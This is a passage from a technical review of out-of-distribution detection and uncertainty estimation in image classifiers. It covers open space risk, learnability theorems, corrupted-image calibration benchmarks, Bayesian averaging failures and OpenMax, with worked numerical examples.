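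A wide set of distributions is a useful warning, even though each one still divides all the probability between cat and dog. But the set will be narrow if the horse's features match those of many training dogs.

### Open space risk

Walter Scheirer and colleagues gave open-set recognition its best-known formal statement in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Take a function f that equals 1 wherever the classifier assigns a given class and 0 elsewhere. Open space, O, is the part of the feature space far from the known training examples. Open space risk is the fraction of the region labelled as the class that lies in open space:

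R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here S is a large ball that contains the training examples and the open space around them. The open-set problem is to find the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_ε(f)

where R_ε is the error on known data and λ sets how much that error counts. Ordinary training minimises only the second term.

A linear classifier does badly on the first term. It divides the space with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it is from the training examples. Suppose the training examples of a class fill a disc of radius 1 in a plane, and everything outside the disc counts as open space. If S is a disc of radius 100 and the boundary cuts it in half, with the training examples on one side, open space makes up 99.98 percent of the half that gets the class's label. This fraction tends to 1 as S grows.

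Scheirer and colleagues proposed the One-vs-Set Machine, which adds a second boundary parallel to the first, so that the class occupies a slab. A slab of width 2 reduces the open fraction to about 99.2 percent, but because the slab is unbounded, the fraction still approaches 100 percent as S grows. A classifier that accepts only a disc of radius 1.5 around the training examples has an open fraction of 56 percent, however large S is. Bounding the region also limits the overconfidence that ReLU networks show far from the data.

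Open space risk measures volume and does not depend on where unknown classes lie. If the features of all horses fall inside the disc of training dogs, a classifier could label every horse a dog and still have an open space risk of zero.

### Too ambiguous or too far away

Classifiers that can decline to answer are much older than deep learning. C. K. Chow's 1970 rule rejects an input when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its top probability is at least 0.8. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) explains that later versions of the problem, which limit the error rate or the number of rejections, lead to the same kind of threshold on expected loss.

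A threshold on distance from the known data behaves differently from a threshold on the top class probability. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a single feature is normally distributed in each class with variance 1 and a mean of −2 for cats and 2 for dogs. The ambiguity rule rejects an input when the top probability is below 0.8, and the distance rule rejects it when the density of the training data at that input is below 0.01.

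| Feature value | Probability of "dog" | Density of training data | Ambiguity rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 | rejects | accepts |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | accepts | accepts |
| 10 | practically 1 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | accepts | rejects |

If the horse has a feature value of 10, only the distance rule rejects it. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) likewise observe in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* that it is easy to construct cases where Chow-style methods are wrongly confident about a new class, because they assess confidence only among the known classes. But if the network's feature only registers whether a muzzle is long, the horse may get a value of 2, and both rules accept it.

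Distance is itself a stand-in for something else. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for OOD detection is the density ratio

p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

which compares how common an input is in the other distribution with how common it is in the training distribution. No other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. A distance or density rule uses only the denominator, which amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are equally common everywhere.

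Li and colleagues illustrate what is lost by scoring with the familiar density alone. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar data are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, and both have variance 1. The values −1 and 1 are equally common in the familiar data, but the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is about 55 times higher at 1. Scoring by the exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while scoring by the density ratio gives 0.921. A better model of the training data would not close this gap, because the missing information concerns the unfamiliar data.

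### What can be guaranteed

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues studied whether a learner that sees only known classes can approach the best available detector as its training set grows. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) derives a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy and uses it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several settings.

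Unknown classes are hard to detect when they overlap with known ones, because the best decision can depend on how common the unknown classes are in the test data. Suppose a detector is trained on pictures of cats and dogs, wolves are an unknown class, and a certain blurred outline is equally common in pictures of dogs and pictures of wolves. The detector makes fewer errors by accepting such outlines if one test image in ten shows a wolf, but by rejecting them if nine in ten do. The training set is the same in both cases, so no learner can make the best choice in both.

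Removing the overlap isn't always enough. An unknown class might begin just outside the known data, so the learner has to find the exact outline of the known classes. A family of models with limited flexibility can't match every possible outline.

Fang also argues that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical settings. For example, the problem is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite and the known and unknown inputs don't overlap. A learner can then memorise every known input in its training data and reject all others, and with enough data it will make almost no mistakes. However, there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so with any real training set this learner would reject practically every new picture of a cat, even though the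 problem is learnable in theory.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker requirement. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every problem in a family, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary size vary from problem to problem. Suppose a detector rejects anything farther than some radius from all training examples, and slowly shrinks this radius as examples accumulate. For any fixed gap between the known and unknown classes, the radius will eventually be smaller than the gap. But no single sample size works for all gaps, so an engineer who doesn't know the gap can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

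Liu and colleagues obtain a guarantee with a definite sample size by using more information. Their learner has a clean set of examples from known classes and a second, unlabelled set in which a fraction α of the examples belong to unknown classes. In one of their examples, a survey of freshwater insects, biologists can often estimate what share of a new sample will belong to species missing from the training set.

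The method starts with any anomaly detector trained on the clean data. For each possible threshold u, let F₀(u) be the fraction of clean examples that score below it, and F_m(u) the fraction of the mixed set. The fraction of unknown examples that score below it must then be

F_a(u) = (F_m(u) − (1 − α) F₀(u)) / α

Suppose α is 0.1, and 80 percent of the clean examples and 72.5 percent of the mixed ones score below some threshold. Then we can calculate F_a, the share of unknown examples below the threshold, without labeling any of them. It is (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.1, or 0.05. An alarm at this threshold therefore catches 95 percent of the unknown examples but also goes off for 20 percent of the known ones.

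The division by α makes the estimate fragile when unknown classes are rare. In this example, an error of one percentage point in F_m changes F_a by ten. Liu and colleagues prove that the method reaches a detection rate of at least 1 − q − ε with probability at least 1 − δ if each of the two sets contains n examples, where

n > ½ ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Here q is the share of unknown examples that the user is willing to miss, and ε allows for sampling error. To detect 90 percent of unknown examples with 95 percent probability, the user can set q and ε to 0.05 each. Then n is about 315,000 when α is 0.1 and about 35 million when α is 0.01.

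The guarantee holds no matter how poor the anomaly detector is, but a poor detector makes it useless. If the scores are random, the method catches 95 percent of the unknown examples by raising an alarm on 95 percent of all examples. An upper bound on α can replace its exact value if unknown examples tend to get higher anomaly scores than known ones, but a loose bound leads to more false alarms.

The share of unknown examples may change after training, but the unknown examples must still come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set. This assumption is reasonable for insects from the same streams but much less reasonable for objects on a road. If the unlabelled footage contains escaped cows and fallen ladders but no mattresses, the guarantee does not cover mattresses.

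In tests on artificial data, Liu and colleagues aimed to detect 95 percent of the unknown examples. They often fell short with small samples and a small α, as the theory predicts, and generally met the guarantee with larger ones.

### The case against supervised detectors

Li and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with a supervised classifier is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while logit-based scores measure whether the model is uncertain about which known label to choose. Neither type of score is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

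In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95 percent accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to the nearest class centre relative to the spread of the features, had an AUROC of only 0.537.

To find out how much of the problem comes from the features, they also trained a linear "oracle" on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points short of perfect when it separated ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from a collection of other classes. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better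 and different training could produce different features.

A second source of error is that detectors lack information about which features distinguish unfamiliar data. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but these directions differed from one unfamiliar dataset to the next. Choosing them for one dataset made detection worse on others.

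Logit-based scores have trouble separating unfamiliar images from familiar but ambiguous ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 0.6. They also tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. At those thresholds, the logit-based scores led to more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images being accepted on average.

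Their argument against epistemic uncertainty as a remedy is more theoretical. As the training set grows without limit, the posterior narrows to a single model and mutual information falls to zero everywhere, even for unfamiliar inputs, so it cannot measure unfamiliarity. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer and three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened with more training data, approaching the performance of a point estimate.

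Mutual information falls to zero as the training data grow when the data eventually determine every weight, as they can in a last layer with fixed features. If the data never constrain some weights, such as those attached to the corner pixels of the MNIST digits, mutual information can stay above zero however much data is added, but only for inputs whose predictions depend on those weights.

Adding an "anything else" class lets a network learn the right question, whether an input belongs to a known class at all, but the examples in the extra class have to be representative. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also tried outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a chosen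 set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than ten percent, which could make it a poor choice for a car driving at night.

The argument shows that a classifier's uncertainty need not reveal unknown classes. The scores can still be useful, since mutual information did much better than chance in Hofman and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues call for methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The density ratio and the impossibility theorems imply that such methods will also need information or assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, as Liu and colleagues' method does.

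### Replies and continued use in 2026

Other researchers have found the same gap between what the features contain and what detectors extract. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested 19 settings with documents, text and images. A classifier with access to the OOD labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1, and no detector without those labels closed the gap. *MOOD* (2026) studied five prediction tasks in materials science and found both detection failures where the features lack the signal and failures where the signal is present but the detectors miss it.

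Balachandran also found that an error in a benchmark can make a detector appear to fail. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, because the supposedly unknown class had been part of the training data. With that class removed and the models retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Some apparent detection failures may therefore be caused by badly built tests, although Balachandran's audit of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that the usual way of building them introduces this error.

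Paplhám and colleagues accept Li's distinction and consider what it implies for evaluating epistemic uncertainty, which they define as regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible prediction. Under logarithmic loss, mutual information is a Bayesian model's own estimate of its regret. To measure the actual regret, they used datasets in which many people had labelled each image, and treated the distribution of these labels as the truth. One dataset was a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty labels per image.

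One study ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each identified regret and by how well each detected OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, for a dataset of faces labelled by age. A good OOD detector may therefore not be good at identifying which familiar images the model could predict better. But the comparison can't establish which method has the right uncertainty about an image of a horse when the only classes are "cat" and "dog", since no distribution over those two classes is correct for it.

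In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, Wang and Chau (2026) propose a method that measures how uncertain the correct label distribution remains when human annotators disagree. They reject OOD detection as a test of this method because people may disagree about a familiar image and agree about an unfamiliar one. They still report OOD results, and an ensemble of five of their models reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all four unfamiliar datasets. A high AUROC in OOD detection therefore does not show that a method measures the kind of uncertainty its designers intended.

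Many researchers still use the proxy. The paper on *probly* (2026), the software library that Paplhám and colleagues used for their comparison, justifies it by describing an input from an unseen distribution as the prototypical case of ignorance. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) treats strong OOD detection as a sign of good epistemic uncertainty. That inference requires the separate assumption that the plausible models will disagree about the new class, and the cat-and-dog example shows how this assumption can fail.

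Even setting up the test is difficult for language models. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) notes that language models' training sets are vast and often undisclosed, so it is unclear what would count as out of distribution. The paper tests the epistemic part of its method on image classifiers instead.

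## Experiments that shift the test images step by step

Researchers can create a covariate shift by altering test images. They train a network on clean photographs, then blur the test images, add noise, rotate them or change their brightness, with increasing severity. Each image keeps its original label, so the researchers can measure accuracy at each level of severity and check whether the network's uncertainty rises as accuracy falls.

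Suppose a network correctly classifies 95 percent of clean images and 60 percent of heavily blurred ones. If its average confidence falls from 95 to 60 percent, a user can tell how far to rely on it in each case. If its average confidence is still 90 percent on the blurred images, the user gets no warning that it is making more errors. If the network remained 95 percent accurate on blurred images, its confidence would not need to fall.

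A large enough shift can make an image's original label wrong. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. Heavy blur can also make an image ambiguous, so some of the extra uncertainty on badly damaged images is aleatoric.

### Calibration that holds only on clean data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out the first large comparison of this kind. They damaged the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways at five intensities, giving 80 damaged versions of each test set. They compared an ordinary network against temperature scaling, dropout sampling, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and variational inference, which approximates the posterior over the weights with a simple distribution. They also tried dropout and variational inference on the last layer alone.

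One of their measures was expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into buckets by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bucket by the number of predictions n_s in it:

ECE = Σ_s (n_s / N) × |accuracy_s − confidence_s|

If 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.75, and another 400 have an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

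The table gives the ECE across the damaged test sets. A quarter of them had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
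| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Temperature scaling calibrated the model well on clean and mildly damaged images, but calibration error grew sharply as the damage increased. The method divides the logits by a constant fitted on clean validation data. Suppose this constant is 2 and the largest logit exceeds its only rival by 4.6. The model's confidence is then 0.91, which is correct if it labels 91 percent of clean images with that gap correctly. If it labels only 70 percent of blurred images with the same gap correctly, its confidence is still 0.91 because the constant has not changed.

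Deep ensembles had the highest accuracy under damage and, in most tests, the best probabilities. To test whether this was because ten networks have more capacity than one, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, but these were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and heavy damage. Five networks provided most of the benefit of an ensemble, and adding more, up to 50, helped a little. Every method's probabilities still got worse as the damage increased.

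The ranking did not hold everywhere. Variational inference did best on MNIST digits that the researchers had heavily rotated or shifted sideways, although it had the lowest accuracy on clean digits and was hard to train on larger problems. On a set of 37 million online advertisements, the researchers simulated shift by replacing some categorical features with random values. Temperature scaling then worsened the median ECE from the ordinary network's 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble, at 0.100, was no better calibrated than the ordinary network, though it had the best median Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

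Ovadia and colleagues also ran some tests with new classes. In one, they trained networks on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then added to the test data sequences from 60 other classes, for which every prediction was bound to be wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the predictions made with at least 90 percent confidence were correct.

All these results concern predictive uncertainty, which can rise without any increase in measured epistemic uncertainty. If both networks in an ensemble of two change their class probabilities from 0.99/0.01 on a clean image to 0.6/0.4 on a blurred one, the ensemble becomes appropriately less confident. Total entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.97 bit, but mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, stays at zero. Good calibration on damaged images is therefore not evidence that the plausible models disagree about them.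 Total uncertainty may still be all a user needs to decide whether to accept an answer. Hofman and colleagues use it to decide which inputs a model should decline, and they find that it should be computed with the same loss the user applies to the answers.

### From roads to rooms

An older test did separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but it changed the whole dataset at once. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) trained networks on one dataset and measured their uncertainty on another. The two tasks were to estimate the depth of every pixel in a photograph and to assign every pixel a class.

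For depth, the network outputs an estimate ŷ and a noise variance σ² for each pixel. In its basic form, the training loss for a pixel with true depth y is

(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

A large σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong depth but increases the second term, so the network does best by predicting a large variance only where it tends to make large errors. The researchers ran each photograph through the network 50 times with dropout on. The variance among the 50 estimated depths is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of the 50 noise variances is the aleatoric part. For pixel classification, they used the variance of the logits and an entropy.

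Make3D contains photographs with laser-measured depths, CamVid contains road scenes, and NYUv2 contains indoor scenes. The units differ between the two tasks.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | a quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | a quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
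| Depth | all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Pixel classes | a quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 0.00196 |
| Pixel classes | all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 0.00136 |
| Pixel classes | a quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 0.0109 |
| Pixel classes | all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 0.0118 |

With the full training sets, epistemic uncertainty was higher on the unfamiliar dataset, as hoped, by a factor of 1.75 for depth and almost nine for pixel classes. Kendall and Gal also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, but their figures support this only for depth. For pixel classes, aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The aleatoric estimate is an output of the network, and training on road images does little to determine what that output should be for images of a kitchen.

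In the depth task, training on all of Make3D instead of a quarter of it reduced epistemic variance on the indoor scenes from 15.0 to 4.87, although none of the added photographs came from the indoor dataset. In the brightness example, adding daylight images also reduced the variance on night-time images. The pixel-class network showed no such reduction.

A single alarm threshold also can't work for both depth networks, because the network trained on a quarter of Make3D had a higher variance on familiar photographs (7.73) than the network trained on all of Make3D had on unfamiliar ones (4.87).

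The paper gives no accuracy figures for the unfamiliar dataset, so we can't tell whether the uncertain pixels were the misclassified ones. The pixel-class test also combines a covariate shift with new classes, because labels for road scenes do not cover the contents of a room.

### How a Bayesian average can do worse than one network

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to approximate the Bayesian average more accurately and found that this often gave worse results on damaged images, although the ensemble and dropout results might suggest the opposite. The paper starts from an earlier result by Izmailov and others, in which the Bayesian average for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 was more than five percentage points more accurate than a point estimate on clean images. Under the heaviest pixelation, its accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 69 percent for the point estimate.

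Their explanation starts with the weights attached to the black corner pixels of the MNIST digits, which keep their prior distribution. When noise brightens the corners of a test image, each sampled network multiplies those pixels by its own random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

In a linear model, these random contributions cancel when the predictions are averaged. If brightness never varied in the training images, its weight in the distance model would keep a prior with mean zero, so positive and negative values would be equally likely. The average prediction at night would be the same as if the model ignored brightness, and only the variance would grow. Izmailov and colleagues prove that this cancellation protects linear models from the harm.

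In a ReLU network, the contributions do not cancel. Suppose noise sets 100 corner pixels to 1, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The sum of these weights then has a standard deviation of 1. If a hidden unit would otherwise receive an input of zero, the point estimate gives an output of zero, because regularisation has set the unused weights to zero. Across the sampled networks, the ReLU replaces negative sums with zero but keeps positive ones, so the unit's average output is about 0.4. The noise shifts many hidden units in this way, and the shifts pass through the later layers. The mechanism that produces useful variance in the brightness example therefore changes the prediction itself here, usually for the worse.

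With one common prior, the Bayesian average of a convolutional network did no better than random guessing on MNIST digits with altered brightness or added fog, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90 percent accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian average of convolutional networks trained on MNIST was almost 20 percentage points less accurate than a point estimate. Rotation, shearing and other geometric changes did much less harm.

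Black corners are the simplest case of a problem that occurs whenever some weighted sum of the input features is constant throughout the training data. Another example is a constant difference in brightness between sky and road. For convolutional networks, the relevant sums are within the small patches that the first layer processes. Noise tends to break such regularities, while rotation and shifting tend to preserve them, which matches the pattern of damage.

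Izmailov and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly. They added noise along either the 50 directions in pixel space in which the MNIST training images vary most or the 50 in which they vary least. The point estimate and the Bayesian average were about equally robust to noise along the high-variation directions. Noise along the low-variation directions hardly affected the point estimate but reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the results on standard types of damage, which change many properties of an image at once.

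One could argue that the random weights correctly reflect ignorance about lit corners. The paper argues that a good model should not be very uncertain about an image that is still clearly recognisable, but this relies on knowledge about images that the standard prior does not contain.

The proposed remedy is to put some of this knowledge into the prior for the first layer:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive constant. The weights have prior variance ασ² + ε in a direction where the training images have variance σ². If the images never vary in a direction, the prior variance is just ε, so changes to an image in that direction barely affect the sampled networks' outputs.

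The new prior improved accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, making the Bayesian average about as accurate as deep ensembles. The Bayesian average still did worse than a point estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the new prior helped little with a convolutional network on MNIST.

This prior assumes that whatever never varied in training does not matter. If that assumption is wrong, the prior removes a useful warning, as the narrow prior does in the brightness example. The assumption would be wrong, for instance, if the difference in brightness between sky and road matters under headlights.

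A deep ensemble implicitly makes much the same assumption. Its members are point estimates, so they all ignore the black corners and agree. This may partly explain why ensembles did so well in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues. Whether the members ignore the corners depends on how they are trained, though. Izmailov and colleagues note that without regularisation, the unused weights stay at their random starting values.

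Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires so much computation that these experiments were limited to small networks and datasets. The harm also depends on the amount of training data. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian average was 53.4 percent accurate even on ordinary test digits, compared with 66.4 percent for the point estimate. With 1,000 digits, the two were practically equal. Raina and Schmah found that Bayesian scores detect unfamiliar inputs better after training on small sets. That is compatible with the lower accuracy here, because leftover prior variance can help detection while making predictions worse.

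### Medical images in 2026

More recently, Löhr and colleagues tested whether credal sets, or sets of plausible probabilities, widen as images get worse. Their method produces wider sets when few training images have features similar to those of the test image. They trained a network on BloodMNIST, a collection of microscope images of blood cells, and damaged the test images with increasing severity. They measured the size of a set as the gap between the highest and lowest plausible probability of each class, averaged over the classes. Their sets grew substantially as accuracy fell, while those from earlier methods, most of which use disagreement within an ensemble, grew only slightly.

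This does not contradict the good results for ensembles in 2019, because the two studies measured different things. An ensemble can become less confident on a damaged image because each member becomes less sure, even if the members still agree. Calibration then remains good while the set of predictions stays small.

Success at OOD detection also does not guarantee that uncertainty grows with the severity of a shift. In the same paper, several ensemble-based methods reached an AUROC of about 0.97 when separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The comparison with the blood-cell test is loose because the training data were different. House numbers also differ from CIFAR-10 images much more than slightly blurred CIFAR-10 images would.

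A second experiment tested whether wider sets lead to better decisions. It used PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, and measured conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the largest losses. With 10,000 test images and a level of 1 percent, CVaR is the mean loss on the 100 images with the largest losses. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3.

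Only losses above a threshold v count towards the excess that the method tries to limit. For each possible prediction, it finds the largest expected excess under any distribution in the credal set, then chooses the prediction for which this worst case is smallest. If the set contains only one distribution, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two classes, and v is 0.5, the chosen prediction is about 0.61 and 0.39. This prediction gives up some average performance for a smaller loss if the less likely class turns out to be correct. When the credal set is wide, the method hedges against all the distributions in it.

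Löhr and colleagues compared CVaR at levels of 1, 5 and 20 percent, on the original test images and at five severities of damage. Their method matched or beat two existing methods for limiting large losses at every level and severity. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs under mild damage and lower under heavy damage. The method also matched or beat an ensemble-based credal set that used the same decision rule, which suggests that its own credal sets contributed to the improvement.

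Spreading probability over several classes can by itself reduce the largest losses, so a lower loss does not mean that the network classifies more tissue correctly.

### One change at a time

A damaged image differs from the original in only one known way, so researchers can attribute a loss of accuracy to the damage. Testing several levels of severity also shows how a network's response changes as the damage increases. With only clean and heavily blurred images, researchers could not distinguish a network whose confidence falls steadily from one whose confidence falls only once the images are unrecognisable.

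The severity scale is somewhat arbitrary, since level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not be equally harmful. Taking the median over 16 types of damage also gives each type equal weight, even though a driver may encounter fog every week but never encounter pixelation.

Outside the laboratory, several things usually change together. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of dogs sitting in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. At night, a road scene is darker, headlights produce glare, longer exposures blur moving objects, and there are fewer pedestrians. Testing these changes separately does not show their combined effect. A network might recognise pedestrians by shape when darkness removes colour, and by colour when blur removes shape, but fail when both are missing.

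The ranking of methods can also change with the type of shift. In Izmailov and colleagues' tests, the Bayesian average was more accurate than the point estimate on STL-10, another photograph collection that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, although it had been less accurate on most kinds of artificial damage. They also tested the methods on images of digits in which ten pixels revealed the correct class during training but not in the test. With a convolutional network, the point estimate was 48.6 percent accurate, the Bayesian average 64.3 percent and the deep ensemble 73.0 percent. With the new prior, the Bayesian average was practically unchanged at 64.4 percent, because the ten pixels varied widely in training and this prior therefore allowed them large weights.

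The networks failed on these digits because a useful clue had disappeared, which is different from the images becoming noisier. A driving network that finds pedestrians by their shadows would lose that clue after dusk, but blurred or noisy daylight images would still contain it.

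## Experiments that hold classes out of training

Researchers test how a classifier treats unknown classes by leaving some classes of a labelled dataset out of training. In a common version with CIFAR-10, a network learns six of the ten classes and is tested on images from all ten. The network scores how likely each image is to belong to one of the known classes, and the AUROC measures how well this score separates the six known classes from the four unknown ones. Results depend on which classes are left out, so researchers usually average the AUROC over five random splits of the classes.

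The known and held-out classes come from the same image collection, so their images should differ mainly in subject. This makes it a cleaner test of unknown classes than comparing CIFAR-10 with house numbers, because those two sets of images also differ in colour, layout and background.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) used this design to study calibration in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*. When a network had learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes, temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error from 0.069 to 0.011. When four classes were missing from training, scaling reduced the error only from 0.346 to 0.230. They had fitted the scaling constant on images of known classes, which contain no information about how confident the network will be on unknown ones.

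### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed OpenMax, one of the first open-set methods for deep networks, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. OpenMax replaces a trained network's softmax step and adds a score for "unknown". It uses all the network's logits, which they call the activation vector. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally gets a high score for "hammerhead", fairly high scores for other sharks and large fish, and low scores for baseballs. An image with a high hammerhead score but without the rest of this pattern may not show a hammerhead.

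The method has two stages. After training, it prepares a model of each class:

1. Average the activation vectors of all the training images of the class that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use for extreme values, to the largest of these distances. Bendale and Boult used the largest 20.

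For a new image, OpenMax then takes the α classes with the highest logits and measures the image's distance d from each class average. The fitted distribution turns this distance into a number F between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the image is farther away than even the most unusual training images. The logit v of the class ranked i is multiplied by the weight

w_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F_i(d_i)

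and everything that the weights remove goes to the unknown class:

v_unknown = Σ_i v_i (1 − w_i)

The formula printed in the paper has the Weibull term the wrong way round, which would make weights rise with distance. The version above follows the paper's description.

Suppose a network with ten classes is shown a picture of a horse and outputs a logit of 10 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.9996. If α is 10 and the picture is far enough from the average dog for F to be 0.8, the weight is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The dog logit falls to 2.8, and the remaining 7.2 goes to "unknown". A softmax over all eleven scores gives "unknown" 0.98 and "dog" 0.01, so OpenMax rejects the picture. For a real dog with an F of 0.05, "dog" keeps a probability of more than 0.999. OpenMax also rejects an image if its highest probability is below a threshold, because some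 unknown objects produce a weak version of a familiar pattern.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network that had learned 1,000 ImageNet classes. The 80,000 test images consisted of 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from 360 unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3 percent of the test set. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, so the gain on the 360 unknown classes alone may have been smaller.

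Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, measured in the space of activation vectors. But they acknowledge that it would probably mistake a new kind of shark for a known one, and their examples of failures include several close relatives of known classes.

OpenMax does not solve the calibration problem either. In Lyu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it raised accuracy from 60.3 to 63.2 percent, with correct rejections counted as correct answers. After temperature scaling, the calibration error was 0.197 with OpenMax and 0.230 without it. On house numbers, the error was slightly higher with OpenMax.

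### Distance against uncertainty

OpenMax uses a single network, so it can flag an input on which all members of an ensemble would agree. In *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019) compared this kind of Weibull score with the entropy of the prediction. They trained networks on pictures of clothing, handwritten digits or house numbers, and used images from other datasets as the unknowns.

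Mundt and colleagues used three kinds of network: an ordinary classifier, a variational classifier, and a generative version of the variational classifier. The variational classifier maps each image to a distribution over internal codes and averages its predictions over 100 samples from that distribution. The generative version also learns to reconstruct the image from the code, so the code has to keep details that the classifier could otherwise discard. They also tried dropout sampling with the two variational networks. They set every threshold so that the network accepted 95 percent of familiar images. The table gives the share of house-number images rejected by networks trained on clothing images.

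| Network | Rejected by entropy | Rejected by Weibull score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 18.2% | 30.7% |
| Variational classifier | 28.8% | 32.1% |
| Variational classifier with dropout | 48.2% | 58.7% |
| Generative classifier | 38.9% | 88.8% |
| Generative classifier with dropout | 50.0% | 94.5% |

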